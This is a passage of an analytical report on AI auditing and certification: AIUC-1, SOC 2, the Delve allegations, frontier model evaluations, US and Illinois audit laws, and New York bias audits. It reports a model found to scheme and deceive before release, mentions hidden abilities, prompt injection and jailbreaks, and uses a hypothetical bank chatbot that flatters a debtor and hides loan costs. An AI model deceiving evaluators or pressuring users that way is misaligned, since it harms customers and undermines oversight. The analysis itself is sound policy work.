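The company seeking a certificate supplies evidence such as policies, configuration settings and activity logs. AIUC-accredited auditors assess the controls, with a reassessment every year. AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry so that enterprises could identify certified providers.

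KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its own agents in August. KPMG (2026) reports that the agent underwent more than 900 tests, including tests for hallucinations, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that the agent reads. The tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as major, and AIUC-1 has each company set severity grades "appropriate to organizational context and risk tolerance". A bank may therefore grade a chatbot's failure to mention the hardship programme as minor.

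AIUC therefore writes the criteria, approves the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. As Zeltser points out, AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority, and no external accreditation body backs it. One advantage over SOC 2 is that vendors have less opportunity to shop around. A vendor can replace a SOC 2 auditor it dislikes, but it can't replace AIUC as the tester without giving up the certificate. But AIUC has an interest in certifying many companies. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that dependence on a few providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence". Every buyer that relies on AIUC's tests will overlook any fault they miss.

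Insurance might counteract the temptation to be lenient. In *AIUC $40m*, a short commentary on AIUC's latest fundraising, Neely (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a standard backed by real insurance underwriting. He argues that an underwriter who puts a price on data leaks, hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

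This is plausible because, unlike an ordinary auditor, an insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to want strict tests. But the insurer pays only if someone makes a claim, and a debtor who never hears of the hardship programme won't make one.

### The AICPA–AIUC offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes it as a pilot that should launch fully in early 2027. Desai, whose firm audits against AIUC-1 and so stands to gain, highlights the quarterly retesting of agents.

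Retesting matters because companies change a chatbot far more often than they change their access controls. If a vendor revised its chatbot's instructions every two weeks, about six versions would go live between quarterly tests, compared with 26 between annual audits. AIUC-1 partly covers changes made between tests by requiring companies to test significant changes internally before release and to name someone who approves material changes to the model or its instructions.

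A certificate for the vendor's chatbot may still be little evidence about the bank's version, which has its own instructions. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a financial institution has configured a particular use properly, and that the institution should check its own deployment. Its examples of suitable evidence for high-risk uses include testing of customer outcomes, conduct and redress "where relevant". AIUC evidently thinks a bank should sometimes test for what worries the debtor, although AIUC-1 doesn't require most of those tests by name.

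### Compliance software

Companies also buy software to help with these audits. One kind connects to a company's systems, collects evidence such as access settings, and organises it for the auditor. Another kind filters the model's replies before they reach the user.

Aguardic sells *AIUC-1 Safety Controls*, a set of filtering rules for companies that want to meet the AIUC-1 standard. The rules block self-harm content, hostile or deceptive replies, and risky advice without a disclaimer. They run continuously and produce logs that serve as audit evidence. The buyer still has to make the judgments. For example, to limit the data an agent collects, the buyer must define which data the agent legitimately needs.

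Financial firms have an industry template for this kind of filter from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for finance. *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation*, a FINOS control, calls for firms to inspect a model's output before it reaches users, so they can "filter or sanitise insecure or unreliable output" and prevent leaks of sensitive data.

A filter can block only what the chatbot writes, so it can't catch a failure to mention the hardship programme. A badly tuned filter could even do harm, for instance by blocking every mention of self-harm, including a reply that gives a distressed customer a crisis number.

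### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that sold compliance software, faked the evidence it was supposed to collect and wrote auditors' conclusions on behalf of "certification mills that rubber stamp reports" (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an account by another compliance vendor, traces the accusation to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. The allegations cover 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them were nearly identical, according to Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*. Later that month a second source, whom DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) identifies as a Delve employee, came forward with internal screenshots and videos.

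Delve denied fabricating audit reports, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations misleading. Inc. reported that the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, and some clients have announced that they are moving to rivals, but neither fact proves fraud. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver took them seriously but said he had not verified them.

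Templates could innocently explain much of the similarity, since SOC 2 reports follow a set structure and small software companies tend to use similar controls. The more serious charge is that someone wrote the auditor's conclusions before the auditor had seen any evidence, which templates could not excuse. But the leaked files were drafts, and pre-filled text in a draft doesn't prove that the auditor never did the tests.

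Captain Compliance reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included a Type II report and other certificates, far less than traditional auditors charge. In Gujarat, fees below the cost of a proper audit were a sign that auditors were skipping measurements. The low prices here also suggest skipped work, but less strongly, because automation can save an auditor time.

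If the allegations are true, the restricted circulation of SOC 2 reports probably helped hide the problem. A buyer usually sees only its own vendors' reports, and one report looks normal even if hundreds of others share its wording. Someone was able to compare them only after a leak. Corporate buyers then reacted quickly, and Sacra reports that established competitors are benefiting as Delve's customers redo their certifications.

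Buyers also have reason to be more careful, since IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable for flawed certificates they relied on. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has issued guidance to help accountants who review other firms' work identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. That should raise the chance of catching a false report.

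### Which risks sell

The scope of these products depends on who asks for them. Before a bank buys software, its purchasing department typically sends the vendor a long questionnaire about security and data handling, and a SOC 2 report answers many of the questions at once. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* suggests AI assurance to companies preparing to sell AI tools to enterprise buyers, and says that technology, security and risk executives often sponsor it. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promises clients that an outside report will shorten sales cycles and lower legal liability. These sales pages are decent evidence of what companies will pay for, though not of what assurance achieves.

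Corporate buyers also help write the criteria. According to Schellman, a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders developed AIUC-1, and 18 of its 51 requirements concern data protection or security. In the worked example in AIUC's submission, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool, and the loss from such a refund would fall mainly on the bank.

Insurers add to the demand for AI audits. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were developing AI assurance services as some insurers were starting to offer cover for AI. An insurer wants to know about failures that are likely to produce claims, so it may care very little if an agent flatters ten thousand borrowers but a lot if it leaks their loan files.

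If a customer sues, a certificate helps the bank show that it took reasonable care. But a test for sales pressure could produce a document showing that the bank knew its chatbot pushed people into expensive extensions, and the customer's lawyers could demand to see it. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a security certificate and advise against testing for sales pressure.

AIUC-1 requires a written plan for harmful outputs that cause "significant customer harm", and suggests that companies get outside help, such as "legal, PR, insurers". Those helpers would mostly protect the company, but the standard also calls for the plan to cover telling customers what happened and what the company is doing about it.

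### Five harms to the bank's customer

The table lists five ways the chatbot could wrong its customer and compares each with the text of AIUC-1 and of the FINOS control on filtering outputs. The FINOS column leaves out the rest of the foundation's catalogue.

| Harm | AIUC-1 | FINOS output control |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Requires a test: "evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months" (D002) | Requires a filter for "insecure or unreliable output", but no periodic outside test |
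| Flattery | Silent, though the test for harmful outputs includes "deception" (C010) | Silent |
| Pressure to buy | Silent, unless the company adds it to the "high-risk outputs as defined in risk taxonomy" (C012), which then require a test | Silent |
| Mishandled distress | Requires a test for "distressed outputs, angry responses, high-risk advice" (C010), but silent on recognising a customer's distress | Silent |
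| No route to a human | Silent. An optional requirement "flags high-risk outputs for human review" (C007) | Silent |

AIUC-1 covers false statements well. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, on the reference site myctrl.tools, lists the outside test as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. The standard also requires a written plan for hallucinations that "cause substantial customer financial loss". But a chatbot that accurately describes a loan extension without mentioning the extra interest hasn't hallucinated. A tester might count the omission as deception, but the standard doesn't define deception precisely enough to guarantee that.

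The same goes for flattery. If the customer mentions that she is leaning towards the extension and the chatbot congratulates her on a sensible decision, it may not have written anything false.

The company decides whether anyone tests for pressure to buy. The title of requirement C012 refers to "customer-defined risk", but the company draws up the list of risks (the taxonomy), not the person in debt. It does so under another requirement, which gives financial advice as one example of a high-risk use. If the list included urging a customer to pay with her rent money, outside experts would have to test for it every quarter, but otherwise they might never test for it.

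The standard recommends detecting and blocking "distressed outputs", which are replies in which the chatbot itself sounds distressed. Testing for angry replies and dangerous advice would give some protection to a customer who writes that she cannot cope, but the standard does not require the chatbot to recognise her state or tell her where to get help.

Another requirement could even work against her. AIUC-1 requires companies to prevent off-topic replies, such as "healthcare advice". Its suggested measures include redirecting users who stray and "restricting access for repeated violations". A bank that applied this clumsily could treat a despairing customer as a nuisance. A sensible bank would make an exception for emergencies, which the standard doesn't prevent.

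myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* confirms that human review of risky replies is optional. Even where a company adopts it, the system triggers the review, and the customer can't request one. Another optional requirement would let users "pause, stop, or redirect system behavior", which is useful but doesn't guarantee access to a person. AIUC-1 does require companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI, but not necessarily how to reach a person.

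### Where the buyer's interests protect the customer

Defenders of these products can fairly say that the debtor benefits greatly from audits she never ordered. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a joint announcement with the AICPA, lists privacy, bias and misuse among the public's growing concerns about AI. Banks also worry about privacy and misuse. If the vendor leaks the debtor's loan file, she risks identity theft and the bank risks lawsuits and lost business. If the chatbot misstates her balance, the bank has to fix the resulting problems. Both also want the service to work when she needs it.

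The bank can also demand terms that no vendor would negotiate with a single borrower. It can refuse to sign until the vendor shows it a report, ask about every failure in that report, and require a right to inspect in the contract. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for AI customers call for an independent assessment, including of outside services, at least once a year. They also call for checks that the people who manage AI systems "do not influence or control the assessment process".

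Some tests protect the customer even when the bank orders them for selfish reasons. The bank may care only about false promises of refunds, which cost it money. But a tester looking for hallucinations will also report false statements that no hardship programme exists, which may save the bank money, as long as the test questions cover both subjects.

The overlap ends where the bank gains from the customer's loss. Suppose the chatbot doesn't mention the extra interest on an extension, and a customer pays $300 more than she would have with full information. Ignoring the risk of default, the bank gains $300. If 5% of such customers find out and get a refund, the bank pays back an average of $15 per customer and keeps $285. It would lose money by staying quiet only if each customer who found out cost it more than $6,000 in refunds, fines and lost business. A data leak is different because the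 bank gains nothing from it, so any cost the bank would bear from a leak is a reason to prevent one.

Mishandled distress falls somewhere in between. The bank doesn't profit from a cruel reply to someone in despair, and a publicised tragedy could damage it badly. But such conversations are rare, and the bank may never learn how they ended. Access to a human is closer to the undisclosed interest case, since the bank saves some staff time whenever a customer gives up on finding one.

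A bank could use AIUC-1 to protect its customers by insisting that the vendor's list of high-risk outputs include undisclosed costs, pressure to pay and failure to respond to distress. Outside testers would then have to examine all three every quarter. These tests might cost the bank revenue, and it would pay more for the chatbot if the vendor passed on the expense of testing.

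## Outside evaluation of frontier models on the developer's terms

The vendor's chatbot runs on an AI laboratory's language model, which outside specialists may have tested before its release. Only a few organisations do this for the most capable models, known as frontier models. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model will deceive or work against the people in charge of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concentrates on threats such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

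These evaluators mostly have weaker financial ties to the developer than an accounting firm has to the vendor that hires it. Taxpayers fund the British institute. Donations fund METR, whose stated policy is to take no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing credits. Apollo Research has received money from both grants and commercial work. But all three need the developer's permission to test a model before its release.

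### What the developer controls

An evaluation before release usually starts with an invitation from the developer, who decides whom to invite, when, and which version of the model to hand over. Brundage and colleagues observe that each arrangement has its own contract, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

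Outside evaluators often have little time. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it warned that the model might be more capable than the tests showed, because the testing was quick and used only simple software for running the model as an agent. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that companies may submit a model to the US government for voluntary testing up to 30 days before public release. A month is enough to run a set of automated tests, but not for an evaluator who finds something odd and wants to design new experiments to investigate it.

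Access also varies. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR could read the model's reasoning (the working text it writes before answering), and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model and its training. This helped METR judge whether the model might be hiding abilities, but METR had to take many of the answers on trust.

In the same report METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because METR had seen sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. Some review is reasonable, since an evaluator who has learned how to get past a model's safeguards could do harm by publishing carelessly. But a reader of an approved report can't tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence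 the conclusions.

Invited evaluators sometimes report serious problems. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version. Brundage and colleagues also cite British and American government testers who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These cases show that the arrangement can improve models, but not how often developers have kept bad results private, since the public wouldn't hear about those.

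An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose future access to a developer's models. For METR, the value of that access replaces the value of the client's future fees as *V* in the model of the auditor's choice. Without it, METR could test models only after release, like any other customer. The developer doesn't have to make threats, since it can invite another evaluator next time. The British institute is in a similar position because it isn't a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation.

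### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Sometimes outsiders do not know that the developer is paying. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems. The best models then solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, which made FrontierMath one of the most striking pieces of evidence for o3's abilities.

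Around the same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI pointed out the change on the forum LessWrong and complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organization's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI held back for checking. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it could access.

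None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but the drop had innocent explanations. OpenAI had used more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. Still, readers of the December result had good reason to want to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, and Epoch AI's contract did not allow it to tell them.

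Requiring evaluators to disclose their funders would have taken almost no effort and prevented most of the damage. OpenAI would still have had access to the answers, which is a reason for evaluators to withhold some questions even from sponsors they trust.

### Why the tests concentrate on catastrophes

The leading developers each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Outside evaluators tend to test for the same risks, partly because developers invite them to help apply the frameworks. The tests are therefore meant to protect the public, including people who have never used a chatbot.

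Giving priority to catastrophic risks is defensible. If testing a model reduces the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 10,000, it saves 100 lives on average. Nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing another product. Few people can assess a model's knowledge of pathogens, so it makes sense for them to do that rather than check how the model describes car loans.

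The customer who is behind on her loan benefits from all this as a member of the public, but much less as a customer. A model that refuses to help make a nerve agent may still praise her bad decision, and she can't switch to a better chatbot if she doesn't notice the problem. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT model in 2025, which shows that such behaviour can get through a developer's own checks.

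Whether a safety framework covers manipulation depends on the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, and said it would deal with the problem through its other rules for models and users. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, focusing on severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that nudges one borrower into paying with her rent money would fall far below that threshold, even if it did the same to thousands of others.

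Developers run their own tests for honesty and flattery, and system cards often report the results. But these tests usually lack the outside scrutiny that tests for weapons and cyberattacks receive. The scarcity of experts is a poor excuse for that gap, because a consumer organisation with no expertise in pathogens could check whether a chatbot mentions the cost of a loan extension.

### Four levels of assurance

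*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would give outside auditors firmer terms. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's own claims.

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks. In a first-level audit, the auditor mostly tests particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to be the baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is a second-level audit, in which the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the whole organisation. That auditor might discover that staff use a version of the model without the safeguards.

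The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, such as giving the auditor a specially prepared model. No audit available today can do that, so a developer could still have deliberately misled its auditor even if the report is clean.

They want access to the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, as well as interviews with staff. To protect secrets, only some of the audit team might see the most sensitive records, on the company's premises. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. That would be a clear improvement on a SOC 2 report, which buyers may rely on for months after the vendor has replaced its model.

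The conflict-of-interest rules are also stricter than current practice:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- People moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up the new role.
- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor.

Disclosure lets readers see an auditor's ties to the client, but it doesn't stop the auditor from wanting next year's contract. That motive, *d* × *V* in the inequality, remains as long as the client chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an oversight body that can revoke auditors' accreditation, which would make a false report both riskier and more expensive.

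Their scheme has the broadest scope of the frontier proposals and would include some harms to individual users. But the auditor would judge the company against its own claims and policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. If none of these addresses flattery, the auditor would have little to measure the model against. The scheme also concentrates on models whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, so it would only partly apply if the vendor had built its chatbot on a model that anyone can download.

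Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could win business from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it hardly explains the proposals for stricter independence, which would make auditors' work harder.

### The White House accord

In the second half of 2026, American politicians began writing outside audits into agreements, laws and bills. The table compares the main ones. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has two rows because it would create two kinds of audit.

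| | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who reads the report | Is conduct towards users in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board | Not expressly |
| Illinois act | The developer | The developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | No |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | The public, with redactions. The Commerce Department also gets an unredacted copy | No |
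| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from firms with a government licence | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department in full, and the public with redactions | No |

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

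The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

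This order of events is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that the auditor will check. That gives the auditor some chance to influence the standards, but it also makes it easy to agree on a narrow job. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet the deadline by giving a large team months of deep access, or by paying a small consultancy to spend a week reviewing controls that the consultancy had helped to design.

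The accord may still achieve something. A board committee that receives a critical written report will find it harder to claim ignorance later, and six rival companies have now publicly accepted that outside checks are normal. The monitoring is supposed to cover the "alignment" of models as well as their capabilities. The risks the accord names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems. Honesty with users is not among them, though a generous auditor might read "alignment" to include it.

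### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits from 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

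The developer hires the auditor and may pay for the work, but payment may not depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

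The ban on paying auditors by result removes the crudest incentive, the one faced by credit rating agencies that were paid only if the issuer published their rating. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The audit provisions don't require random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements by a second auditor, which were central to the Gujarat reform.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, mainly by writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. The act lists the topics a framework must cover, but the developer sets the thresholds for danger. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate testing" will pass more easily than one that promises 500 hours of testing by outside experts. Publication partly counters this, since critics can read the framework and complain that it is vague.

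Redactions are a bigger weakness. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removes. The act gives the attorney general access to the report on request, subject to the same redactions. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure therefore has no right under the audit provisions to read the removed text.

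Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalties under the Illinois act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Individuals can't sue under the act, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

She would rarely have grounds to do so anyway. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons, an autonomous crime such as a cyberattack, or a model that escapes control. Suppose chatbots built on one model left out the cost of loan extensions, and four million borrowers each paid an extra $300 as a result. The risk of that $1.2 billion loss would fall outside the definition because the loss would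 be spread across four million separate conversations. So would the risk from a pattern of chatbots responding badly to people in despair, even if far more than 50 of them died.

Lawmakers could have drawn the scope differently, as another bill shows. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced, provides for audits of frontier developers and also requires them and large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children.

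### The federal bill that OpenAI backs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit on terms that closely follow the Illinois act. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also undergo continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization" (IVO). A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs.

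The licensed verifier would be much more useful than the Illinois auditor because it would judge whether the developer's framework is adequate, not only whether the developer followed it. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is demanding, but so vague that two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

Other provisions would make it harder to hide a bad finding. The verifier would have to report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no private draft to negotiate over. The department could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, somewhat like Gujarat's back-checks, and could examine whether the developer had redacted too much from the public version. If a verifier concluded that a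 model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use.

But the developer would still choose and retain the verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomes the resulting competition. It argues that no developer would want a slow or incompetent verifier, "not to mention one that charges a higher price", and that the threat of losing their licence would keep verifiers' work rigorous. Observers of client-paid audits in Gujarat, where cheap audits left out the measurements, were worried by this same competition on price and speed. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the Commerce Department would notice poor work and act on it.

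Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill would also make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt it. But immunity lowers *L*, what a verifier loses if it is caught, and leaves the loss of its licence as the main deterrent.

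OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may sincerely want better checks, but it could also gain from replacing state laws with a single federal one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the Illinois act among the bill's targets, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

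The bill would leave alone general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, and laws protecting minors. The state laws it would displace don't cover the debtor's problem, so she would lose little if it passed. She would also gain little as a customer, because its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as Illinois's. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors has been pushing for an addition on keeping models contained during testing.

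### Auditors who ask for rules

Some of the strongest calls for rules come from firms that sell audits. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of audit quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't."

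Both firms could profit from such rules. Minimum qualifications keep out new competitors, and accreditation favours firms that, like Desai's, already have it. If the rules favoured experience with SOC 2 over experience with language models, they might exclude the people best able to find out how a model behaves. Desai avoids that mistake by arguing that the work needs both kinds of expertise.

The argument about undercutting is sound, even though it is self-interested. When buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a firm that skips the expensive tests can charge less and win the contract. Minimum standards help both honest firms and the public. But the reforms auditors propose would mostly make audits more competent and conflicts of interest more visible. The developer would still choose the auditor and decide most of what to examine, so an auditor could meet all of Desai's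 conditions and spend a year inside a laboratory without ever asking its model about a late car payment.

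## New York City's bias audits: a protection for job applicants bought by employers

Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, but New York City has required a different kind of AI audit since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an outside auditor check each year whether the software favours one sex or some racial groups. This is the longest-running compulsory AI audit meant to protect the people a system is used to assess. Few employers have published an audit, only partly because they pay the auditors.

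### What the employer must do

Suppose the bank with the chatbot also uses software to rank applicants for its call centre. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* makes this unlawful unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. The bank must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the software on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the software and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess, which it can do by posting a notice on its jobs page.

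The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, if there is one, but the rules don't require the bank to offer one. An applicant who dislikes what she reads may be able to opt out only by not applying.

The law covers hiring and promotion, and it applies to employers and employment agencies but not to the vendors that build the software. The audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

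### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the call centre and the software puts forward 50 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. The women's impact ratio is then 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which means a woman is 60% as likely as a man to be put forward.

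American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since the men who applied might have had more relevant experience, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the process is fair.

New York's law requires the bank to publish its impact ratio of 0.6 but sets no minimum, so the bank may keep using the software. The city's rules give a hypothetical example in which software scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The rules require nothing further of that employer. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

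When a group is small, one person's score can also change its ratio a lot. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored well. If a fourth had, their ratio would have been 0.44 instead of 0.33.

When software scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the bank interviews the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is 43% of a man's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

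Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the software alone would miss a recruiter who rejects most of the women the software recommends.

### Deciding whether the law applies

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So if the bank gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, it needs an audit. If it cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it can use the same software without one.

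For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken this definition. During the public consultation, civil society groups had warned that employers would use the definition to declare themselves exempt.

Each employer makes that decision for itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers did in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' profiles on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

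The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, they found reports from 14 and notices from 12. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without finding one.

The 95% of employers with no published audit may not all have broken the law. Some might not use such software, or might have decided that theirs is exempt. Others might still be looking for an auditor, have put the report on an obscure page, or have hidden a bad report. Some may have emailed their notices to applicants, so the students, who didn't apply for jobs, would not have seen them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have.

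Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but the law's definition is so easy to avoid meeting that an employer could use the software heavily and still truthfully say so. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent hiring for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

### Choosing the auditor and supplying the data

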